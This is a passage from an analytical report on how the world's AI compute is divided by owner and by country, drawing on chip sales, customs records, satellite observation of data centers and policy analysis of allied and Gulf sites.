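The total nearly tripled during 2025. Quarterly sales are a better guide to the current pace, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that they had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly 6-fold a year, as Nvidia's H100 went into mass production after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year is higher because it goes back to 2022 and so includes that surge. Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

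These rates allow a rough update. Companies sold about 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, which brought the cumulative total to 16.5 million. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold per year, the next four quarters would have added about 29 million, for a total of around 45 million H100e by the end of September 2026. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 35 million would have been running by then.

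More recent data support an estimate of this size. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that compute capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Multiplying the cumulative total by that factor gives about 43 million. *Data Insights* also estimated TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, 2.5 times the estimate for the same quarter of 2025.

### Dividing the chips among owners

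Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign because, through 2025, each company kept the chips it designed. Nvidia sells to many buyers and does not publish a list of them, but it does disclose what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch AI uses these disclosures to set the combined share of the five hyperscalers.

Nvidia's statements about its largest customers do not always cover the same group. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers," which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers," a group that also includes Meta. The percentage barely changed even though Meta was added, which means the combined share of the five companies had fallen.

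Epoch AI then divides the combined share using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. For 2025 it assigns 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. It checks these numbers against each company's capital spending. The analysts estimated Meta's share at 11% in 2024. At the same share in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's spending during its AI expansion, so Epoch AI raised the 2025 figure.

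Large buyers also pay less per chip. Suppose they account for a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*. Each dollar then buys them more chips than the average price implies, by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3 to 6% on this basis.

There is less evidence for Oracle's share, but it can be checked against one large site. A 7 to 8% share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. Its data center in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, held about 250,000 H100e by September. That is about half of the implied purchases, which is plausible for Oracle's biggest project.

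CoreWeave discloses more than most owners. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, then 850 megawatts a year later without a chip count. To estimate how many chips it added, Epoch AI divides the added power by the power each chip uses, including its share of the server and other equipment. That figure ranges from about 1,470 watts for an H100 to 2,260 watts for a B300. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

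For China, Epoch AI counts the Nvidia and AMD chips designed for the Chinese market, an estimated 10 to 20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the 2022 controls, and all of Huawei's output. It groups Chinese buyers together because it has no breakdown by company.

### Who owned the compute at the end of 2025

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the four largest hyperscalers. The table covers five of the owners that Epoch AI tracks, and the Epoch AI dataset also has separate estimates for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

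| Owner | H100e | Main evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Broadcom's revenue; Google's share of Nvidia's revenue | 3.1–4.5 million for TPUs alone |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Analysts' estimates; capital spending | Share of AMD's main AI chips could be 30–60% |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | Nvidia's revenue from China; analysts' estimates for Huawei | Excludes smuggled chips |
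| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | Company reports of chips and power | 811,000–866,000 |
| xAI | about 550,000 | Estimates for two data centers in Memphis | May lag behind deliveries |

The estimates for different owners are often wrong in the same direction. If Nvidia's average price was lower than Epoch AI assumes, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle all own more chips than estimated, and their order may not change. Two companies' ranges can therefore overlap even when the evidence clearly shows which one has more Nvidia chips. Some of this shared error cancels out in percentages, but a change in Nvidia's total still affects how its customers' shares compare with those of TPU or Ascend owners.

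The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 78% of the world total, and China owned 5%. Smaller cloud companies probably own much of the remaining sixth, along with research laboratories and businesses that run their own models. Some of these chips belong to projects supported by foreign governments, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI." Sales to these projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Singapore and four US allies (Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom). The United States and its allies therefore owned at least 78% of the world's AI compute and at most about 95%.

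Part of the unassigned sixth is in China. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into the country in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's sales already include these chips, so an analyst who adds them to China's total has to subtract them from the unassigned sixth, which leaves the world total unchanged.

### Where ownership is unclear

Epoch AI aims to show which companies control the world's compute, and says it assigns ownership informally rather than by strict legal criteria, partly because of joint ventures. xAI shares ownership of Colossus 2, the larger of its Memphis data centers, with outside investors, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will raise the same problem. Companies often finance such projects through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds one project's assets and debts. The vehicle may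 legally own chips that only the technology company uses. How Epoch AI assigns a joint venture's chips affects a comparison between countries only when the partners come from different countries.

When a data center is leased, one company may own the building and another the chips. In Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips and OpenAI uses them. A count by chip owner assigns the compute to Oracle, while a search of property records would lead to Crusoe and Blue Owl. Companies also rent chips from each other. Microsoft rents some from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, so adding up the capacity each company offers would count those chips twice.

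Shell companies can hide the real buyer. If a front company in Singapore buys Nvidia chips for a customer in China, Epoch AI's method leaves them in the unassigned group unless its smuggling estimate captures them. Legally purchased chips can end up in that group too. Epoch AI identifies Chinese ownership mainly by chip model, so it would miss H100s that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought for a data center abroad, although a strict count by owner would assign them to China.

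Ownership is also a poor guide to which AI developers have the most compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google divides its chips among its own laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, now belongs to SpaceX after a merger, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a dataset, launched in September 2026, that tracks the users of chips separately from their owners.

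Some developers are starting to buy their own chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom planned to deliver about 1 gigawatt of them during 2026. Epoch AI estimates this at roughly 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20% of the year's production. Counting every TPU as Google's therefore overstates Google's share but doesn't change the American total.

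## Working out where the chips are

The largest chip owners have data centers in many countries, so a list of owners does not show where the chips are. Cloud companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips among those countries. According to one study covered by Time, they treat this as "highly confidential information." Governments have no automatic way of finding out either. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes location verification (technical checks on where a chip is) as a proposal for enforcing export controls. Analysts therefore have to estimate how many chips are in each country, either by following shipments through customs records or by observing data centers from outside.

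### Following shipments through customs

Customs offices record the value, trading partner and product code of goods that cross the border. The first six digits of the code mean the same thing in nearly every country, and many countries add further digits of their own. AI hardware falls under several codes because it is shipped as separate chips, circuit boards and finished servers. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses 8542.31 for processors and 8471.80 for servers. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), from a trade-data vendor, puts most GPUs under the ten-digit code 8473.30.1180. Since many countries do not report trade at ten digits, its worldwide figures use the broader 8473.30, which covers computer parts in general.

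None of the six-digit codes separates AI accelerators from other electronics. World Trade Atlas, which groups several of them as "AI-related," warns that they include all processors, memory and computer assemblies. Categories this broad can hide even a very large change in AI hardware. OEC's total for world imports under 8542.31 fell 15% in 2023, from $356 billion to $304 billion, even though sales of AI chips were rising rapidly. Ordinary chips made up so much of the category that a fall in demand for them outweighed the growth in AI chips.

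Ten-digit codes allow a finer selection. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to pick out the codes in US trade data that cover products for AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them grew 73% from 2023 to 2025, compared with 3% for all other imports. But the selection covers whatever companies use to build and run AI data centers, so it doesn't show how many accelerators were imported.

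To get from import values to compute, an analyst needs three more estimates:

H100e = import value × AI hardware's share of it ÷ price per accelerator × H100e per accelerator

Suppose a country imports $10 billion of servers, and AI servers make up 80% of the value. If the AI servers contain B300s, at $50,000 per chip including its share of the server, the country has gained 160,000 chips, or about 370,000 H100e. If they contain H200s, at $32,000 per chip, it has gained 250,000 chips, or 250,000 H100e. The import value is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to learn the mix of chips from other evidence, such as company reports.

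Many chips also cross more than one border on the way to a data center. Waugh found that Mexico is a key market for both American imports and American exports of AI-related products. Suppose Taiwan sends $4 billion of accelerators to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers and sells those to a data center in Texas for $5 billion. Adding up the imports of Mexico and the United States would count every chip twice. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports would leave it with minus $1 billion of hardware, because the price of the servers includes other parts and labor. The analyst can avoid both problems by converting each shipment into chips first:

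Chips that stay = chips imported + chips made in the country − chips exported

Mexico's total is then zero, and all the chips count toward the United States. Subtracting exports also matters for Hong Kong, which OEC lists as the largest importer of processors in 2023 and describes as a re-export hub. A ranking by gross imports would count chips that only passed through Hong Kong as its own.

Epoch AI published its own estimate of where AI chips end up, the Chip Imports explorer, in October 2026 and updated it in November. The explorer relies on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US takes over 70% of global AI compute, widening its lead over China"; 何, 2026). Most of the world's supply therefore ships first from Taiwan. Some trade databases list Taiwan only as "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere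 specified), so an analyst who searches for "Taiwan" would miss the most important exporter.

Customs records miss chips that a country both makes and installs. This gap matters most for China, so Epoch AI adds data on domestic production. Trading partners' records can also disagree. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who used only Malaysia's figures would place most of those servers in Malaysia instead of China.

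### National shares since 2022

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% is in all other countries, including US allies, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia. If these shares are right, the United States and its allies have between 7 and 9 times as much of this compute as China by location. The lower figure counts only the United States, and the upper figure assumes that the entire 18% is in allied countries.

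The American share has been rising. 何 reports that the United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. At the sales growth estimated in the previous section, those six months account for about 40% of all AI compute sold since 2022. The American share up to the end of 2025 would then have been about 68%, since 0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 78% = 72%. Because a cumulative share changes slowly, the 72% understates the American share of the newest hardware.

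China's share is much larger by number of chips than by compute. 何 puts it at 18%, and attributes the difference to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

These shares show where hardware went, and some of it may not be running yet. They are also not directly comparable with the count by owner, in which Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which could explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%.

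### Observing data centers from outside

The other method starts from individual sites. Analysts find them through company announcements, building permits and local news, then follow construction in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Dividing that power by each accelerator's consumption, as Epoch AI did for CoreWeave, gives an estimate of the number of chips, but the analyst has to know or guess which chips they are.

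Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a Huawei campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. It estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power, which runs the computers but not their cooling. Builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. The estimate includes only buildings in the West and South zones, because the North Zone did not receive enough cooling for AI work.

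A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI looks for signs that it is in use. In an image from March 2026, water vapor appeared above some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4's towers showed no vapor, and a crane still stood over the building. By May the crane was no longer a concern, cars were parked in front of Building 4, and some of its fans had colored smears around them. Such smears appear when a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the fan turns in between.

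| Date | Building | Main evidence | Total H100e | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | Finished structure, moving fans | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | Finished structure, moving fans, parked cars | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 5 | Finished structure, moving fans | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | Completion filing in September, plus three months to install servers | 104,000 | 216 MW |
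| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | Construction times of similar buildings | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The H100e figures come from the campus's estimated 8-bit speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 81,000 H100e. If all the chips were Ascend 910Cs, at about 0.8 H100e each, there would be about 100,000 of them. Epoch AI believes that the campus also uses older and slower 910Bs, which would make the number of chips higher.

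Building 6 shows how company statements enter the calculation. It can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes that these will be the 950DT version, based on the timing, and that the building will be 76% full:

100,000 chips × 76% × about 0.5 H100e = about 38,000 H100e

The projected total rises by about the same amount, from 104,000 to 141,000. The 76% is the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, and Epoch AI also applies it to the other buildings. If Huawei's racks are all full, the current total is closer to 107,000 H100e than 81,000.

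The opening dates of future buildings are less certain. For Building 6, Epoch AI averages two estimates. One is based on earlier buildings at Horinger, which took about two years, and the other on a similar Huawei building in Wuhu, which took about 550 days. Epoch AI mentions a report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but leaves this unconfirmed second phase out of its projections.

Electricity explains little of the campus's modest computing capacity. At the server power ratings given earlier, 170 megawatts of B300s would provide about 200,000 H100e, 2.5 times the current estimate. Building 6 is projected to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt, compared with 480 for the campus today. Part of the reason is that H100e doesn't measure memory bandwidth or fast links, which are the 950DT's main strengths.

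Epoch AI calculates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, 14 times as much as Horinger. The national ratio from customs data is half as large. Comparing two sites can exaggerate the gap between two countries if one concentrates more of its chips in giant data centers.

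Site observations are also a weak basis for estimating national shares. Epoch AI's directory covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and it may not cover the same proportion in every country. It probably misses small sites and accelerators in rented rooms of ordinary data centers. Site observations are better for checking whether a particular project exists and is running, which customs records cannot show.

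### The split of 75% and 15%

Many publications give the United States 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, says the United States "currently controls" about 75% and labels the numbers as estimates for 2025–26. The 75% and 15% figures come from the 2025 register of AI clusters (large groups of linked chips) mentioned earlier, which covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Its compilers considered the overall distribution broadly representative but acknowledged that coverage varied across companies, sectors and types of hardware.

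Low coverage biases the shares if the register misses a larger proportion of capacity in some countries than in others. If it included 20% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity, for example, the true American lead would be 2.5 to 1 instead of the register's 5 to 1. If the coverage rates were reversed, the lead would be 10 to 1. Both cases are consistent with overall coverage of 10 to 20%.

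The register may cover China less well than other countries. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted the register's data through July 2025, included only verified Chinese systems and called the results lower-bound estimates. Yet the customs-based estimate gives China a smaller share than the register did. This does not show which way the register was biased, because the two sources measure different things. The register is a snapshot of known clusters, measured by 16-bit speed, while the customs-based estimate covers all the AI compute that countries have received since 2022.

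Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a later graphic based on the register, gives yet another set of shares. It adds up the 16-bit speeds of 482 existing clusters with known locations and speeds.

| Source | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early register, as repeated by MUFG | 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| 482 existing clusters, from Visuals for Humans | 77.6% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
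| Customs and production data since 2022, from Epoch AI | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

The American share is similar in all three rows, so the old 75% is still a reasonable approximation. The 15% for China is less useful. Replacing it with 10% raises the American lead from 5:1 to more than 7:1. The register also appears to undercount the rest of the world, which matters for a comparison that includes US allies.

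### Planned sites counted as working ones

China has the second-largest share of AI compute among the existing clusters in the register, at 10.8%. Some charts rank the United Arab Emirates second, ahead of China, apparently because they include planned data centers as well as working ones.

The totals in one such chart are too large to describe working chips. Voronoi, a data graphics website, says the ten leading countries "collectively operate" 496 clusters with a combined capacity of 79 million H100s, and cites Epoch AI's dataset as the source. But Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold worldwide came to just over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even the rough estimate of 45 million for the end of September 2026 is far below 79 million.

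Electricity use provides another check. The Decoder reports that the 15 million H100e needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. At the same efficiency, 79 million would need more than 50 gigawatts, or about ten times the city's use. Newer chips would need less power, but the chart would still imply a fleet several times the size of the one that existed at the start of 2026.

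Counting planned sites can change a ranking because a single announcement may cover more compute than a country has running. One gigawatt of B300 servers would provide about 1.2 million H100e. A country with no working AI chips and plans for 2 gigawatts would therefore rank above China, which has 1.8 million H100e within its borders by ChinaTalk's count. Some of these plans may take years, change size or never go ahead, and by the time the chips arrive, other countries will have added more of their own.

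Counting planned clusters with existing ones also puts China at a disadvantage against countries that publish more. The Federal Reserve charts the two separately, with plans running through 2030, and omits China from the chart of planned clusters because it found too little information about Chinese projects. Adding the charts together would count other countries' announced projects but none of China's. The register's list of planned sites can indicate where companies intend to build, but a count of installed capacity should include only existing sites.

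### Counting buildings

The number of data centers in a country, another common figure, is a poor guide to its AI compute. The United States has 5,427 by one widely quoted count, but most data centers store files, run websites or process payments, and many contain no AI accelerators. The 86 sites covered by Epoch AI, spread over several countries, contain 44% of the world's AI compute, so the vast majority of the 5,427 can matter only a little for AI.

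A count of buildings also gives every site the same weight. Colossus 2 and Horinger would each add one to their country's total, although Colossus 2 has about 14 times the compute. Within Horinger, the North Zone's buildings would count as much as the ones that house Huawei's accelerators.

Counting cloud regions has a similar problem. A region is a group of data centers that a cloud company offers to customers as one location. The study that Time covered counted the regions with advanced GPUs in each country, because the companies did not disclose how many chips each region had. This excludes sites without such GPUs, but a region with 1,000 of them counts the same as one with 100,000. The count also leaves out other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, and the data centers that companies like Meta keep for their own use. It can show where customers can rent AI chips, but not how much compute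 each country has.

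## Data centers on allied soil

Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of AI compute according to the customs estimates, and US allies have only part of that. Published figures for individual allies are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the sites in its directory as mostly American and estimates the directory's coverage of the world's AI compute at 46% in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

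### Europe and the other allies

The broadest European figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about the continent's future in AI. The forecast lists existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts and projects that Europe, including the UK and Norway, will have around 2 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by the end of 2026. It puts Europe's current share of world AI compute at roughly 5%, down from 6 to 7% in early 2025.

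The sites in Epoch AI's directory averaged about 1,050 H100e per megawatt of IT power in early September 2026, according to a copy of the data published by Globaia (2026). At that rate, 2 gigawatts would be 2.1 million H100e. If the 2 gigawatts include cooling and other overhead, which add about 30% at Epoch AI's sites, the figure falls to 1.6 million. The 5% share gives a similar result. Epoch AI's sites had 13.9 million H100e in September, about 44% of the world total, which implies 32 million worldwide and 1.6 million in Europe.

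A count of large sites gives a much lower figure for Europe. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI put that campus at 818,000 H100e in late November. The two European figures can both be right if much of the continent's compute is in smaller sites or opened in the second half of the year.

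| Place | Known capacity | Large projects announced |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including the UK | about 2 GW, or 1.6–2.1 million H100e (end of 2026) | almost 21 GW in total by 2031 |
| Australia | 41 MW, 46,000 H100e at one site (August 2026) | gigawatt-scale plans |
| Japan | about 6,000 H100e in one public system | – |
| South Korea | no major known site (June 2026) | 3 GW and 1 GW |
| Canada | no national figure | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW |
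| Taiwan | no national figure | – |

The Japanese entry is ABCI 3.0, a government research system. Introl's *Japan AI Infrastructure* rates it at 6.2 exaflops (6.2 million TFLOPS), which equals the 16-bit speed of about 6,300 H200s. Japan certainly has more compute than this, since its cloud companies are also buying AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major concentration of chips in South Korea, but they found Amazon or Google renting out chips of the H100's generation there. Customs records don't include the chips that Taiwan makes and keeps.

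Because of these gaps, the allies' combined total could be anywhere between 1.6 million and 5.8 million H100e. Europe alone has at least 1.6 million on the broader estimate. The upper figure is 18% of the world's 32 million, and it assumes that every chip outside the United States and China is in an allied country. The true total must be lower than that, because the Gulf, Southeast Asia and India also have chips.

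### American and local owners in allied countries

It is unclear which of the hyperscalers' sites in allied countries is the largest, but spending gives a rough indication of their size. Microsoft has announced $3.2 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure in Sweden, and Google €1 billion for its campus in Finland, according to the Swedish investment firm EQT. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that a 42-megawatt site with 51,000 H100e cost $1.6 billion. At that price, Microsoft could buy about 100,000 H100e if it spent its whole Swedish budget on AI, but some of the money will go to other cloud infrastructure.

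CoreWeave, which owns the chips at the Norwegian site, is American but not a hyperscaler. Among companies based in allied countries, Britain's Nscale has one of the larger projects. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that it will have 265,000 H100e and 92 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. That is 2,900 H100e per megawatt, more than twice the figure for CoreWeave's site, which suggests that Epoch AI expects the project to use Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Firmus, a company founded in Australia, has 18,400 B300s in Melbourne. Epoch AI estimates that they started running in August 2026, two months after Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported no major known site in the country.

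Government systems are smaller. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 accelerators of the H100's generation, and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. The European Union is adding up to 25,000 H100e to each of several public supercomputers, which it calls AI Factories. It also plans up to five much larger Gigafactories. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* puts each at 100,000 H100e or more, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe each as having around 100,000 AI chips, which would be 230,000 H100e if the chips were B300s. Construction of the Gigafactories had not begun by June 2026. At the minimum size, all five together would have half as much compute as OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had in November.

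### The Gulf: running and announced

The Gulf's largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the project, which is part of an agreement between the U.S. and Emirati governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the work with American partners. OpenAI will use the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE.

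| Project | Status in late 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain | In service before Iranian strikes in March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Abu Dhabi campus, first two buildings | Built, undergoing commissioning | 200 MW |
| Stargate UAE, including those buildings | Under construction, projected for early 2028 | 1,000 MW, 2.0 million H100e |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Announced | 4 GW |
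| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Announced, still raising money | over 6 GW |

None of the capacity figures in this table are for chips that are already running. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings have entered commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah*, the source for the Saudi plan, reported in September that Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion. The Emirati and Saudi plans total more than 11 gigawatts, equal to 70% of the IT power of all 99 sites that Epoch AI covered worldwide in late November.

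Chip supply could also delay the projected dates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, roughly enough B300s to fill the first 200 megawatts. Reaching 2.0 million H100e would take about 230,000 chips even if all were Rubins, and acquiring that many would use more than two years of the allowance.

War has complicated the plans. Iran struck two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE, damaged a third in Bahrain, and publicly threatened Stargate UAE. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that in September the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Work on the original campus has continued, and Epoch AI still projected a full gigawatt there in November.

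### From location to owner

Counting by owner instead of location moves some of these chips to another country. Four sites with published estimates show how.

| Site | H100e | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave Norway | 51,000 | Norway | United States | United States (possibly OpenAI) |
| Narvik (projected) | 265,000 | Norway | UK (likely Nscale) | United States (likely Microsoft) |
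| Vineland, New Jersey | 57,000 | United States | Netherlands (Nebius) | United States (likely Microsoft) |
| Stargate UAE (projected) | 2,021,000 | UAE | UAE (likely G42) | United States (OpenAI) |

The New Jersey site shows that allied companies own chips in the United States, but American companies own much more compute abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while only about 68% of the world's compute was in the United States. American companies therefore owned at least 10% of the world total, or 2 million H100e, abroad, nearly twice what Chinese companies owned. The 78% and 68% figures are estimates that could be off by several points, and some of the chips abroad were in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or other places outside the alliance.

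Countries other than the United States and China hosted roughly a fifth of the world's compute at the time, so American companies owned about half of the compute in those countries. If the same proportion holds for Europe, which hosts 5% of the world's compute, then Europe owns 2.5%.

Mixing the two methods counts some chips twice. CoreWeave's chips in Norway, for example, would appear both in the company's 850,000 H100e and in Norway's total. Suppose an analyst takes the American total by owner, 78%, and adds 10% for chips located in allied countries. If American companies own half of the allied chips, the correct total for the bloc is 83%, not 88%. At the end of 2025, the extra 5% would have been 1 million H100e, about as much compute as Chinese companies owned.

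Counting every chip by location, or every chip by owner, avoids this. Switching from location to owner moves CoreWeave's chips in Norway to the US count, but the combined total for the United States and its allies stays the same. The switch also adds Amazon's Gulf data centers to the combined total, because they are located outside the bloc but owned by a company inside it.

### Who controls an American data center abroad

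On one view, the owner and US law determine how a foreign data center is used. The owner runs the software and can shut out a customer remotely. Amazon's standard cloud contract, for instance, lets it end a customer's service to comply with the law or a government request. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the US government demand data held there, and export rules give it power over replacement chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also point out that a host does not automatically control the models trained on its soil, and that a model running there falls behind without updates from its developer.

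These powers have limits. The CLOUD Act covers data and does not let American officials choose what a Norwegian data center computes. An order from Washington binds CoreWeave, but not the Norwegian grid operator or CoreWeave's landlord. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave leases its whole building from Bulk Infrastructure, a Norwegian company.

The other view is that the host government has leverage because it controls land, electricity and police. It can refuse a building permit, tax the operator, require local partners or keep certain data in the country. Permits give it the most leverage before construction, when the company can still go elsewhere. Electricity gives it leverage afterward too, especially where the state owns the utilities, as in the UAE. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power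 advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The government will therefore have to decide how much of its grid to give the project.

Some allied governments can also seize property. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate it, although these lapse after a week unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days regardless. The Netherlands came close to a takeover in September 2025, when it used a 1952 law to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. The law gave the government power over the company's Dutch headquarters but not over the foreign factories it depended on. A government that seized an American data center would similarly depend on suppliers outside its control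 for software, spare parts and new chips.

Contracts could give a host country firmer rights, but public promises are often weaker. OpenAI proposed giving Norwegian startups and researchers priority access to its Stargate Norway project, with spare capacity going to users elsewhere in northern Europe, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Norway*. Norway could enforce that priority only if a binding agreement or license included it.

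Overall, the owner has more say over daily use, while the host has more say over whether the site can exist and keep running. As in the Malaysian example, each can obstruct the work but not guarantee it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosts could gain leverage like that of oil exporters, because a credible threat to take even a single-digit percentage of world compute offline would do real harm. The threat is weaker while supply is growing fast. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world adds about 8% to its compute each month and would replace a 5% loss in under three weeks. Customers who relied on the lost chips could still suffer badly.

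### Carnegie's model and the case for a coalition

*The Compute Coalition* examines where companies will build next. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the same 100-megawatt data center, filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in ten countries. For each country, they estimated how long the site would take to open and added up its revenue and costs over 12 years, assuming the chips would be replaced every four years. They discounted later cash flows by about 6% a year and included a value for the business at the end of the 12 years.

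Delay mattered most among the factors governments can influence. A one-year delay cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks cost $338 million. Chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the construction budget and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labor save little.

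| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| UK | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

In estimates that excluded the war with Iran, the UAE ranked first, with a lifetime value 3.5% above that of the United States. In a scenario with a six-month delay, higher building costs and war insurance, its value was 1.7% below the US figure. With a year's delay and still higher costs, it was 7.8% below, and the UAE ranked sixth.

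The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that a data center earns the same revenue in every country. In the model, 5% more revenue raises lifetime value by 8.5%, so a 2% difference in revenue would be enough to cancel the UAE's lead. Cloud prices in most countries were within 10% of one another, which still allows differences much larger than 2%. South Korean prices were 23% higher, which could make the country far more attractive than its slow construction suggests. The timelines are also partly subjective, since some countries have few comparable projects. The finding that delays are expensive is therefore more reliable than the order of the countries.

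Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore argue for a coalition of democracies. They expect power shortages and local opposition to limit building in the United States. They favor working with the Gulf but warn against relying on it, citing the war, Gulf governments' ties to China and their interest in using AI for surveillance. The Gulf states also generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that allies speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidizing power, and make it easier to invest in one another's data centers.

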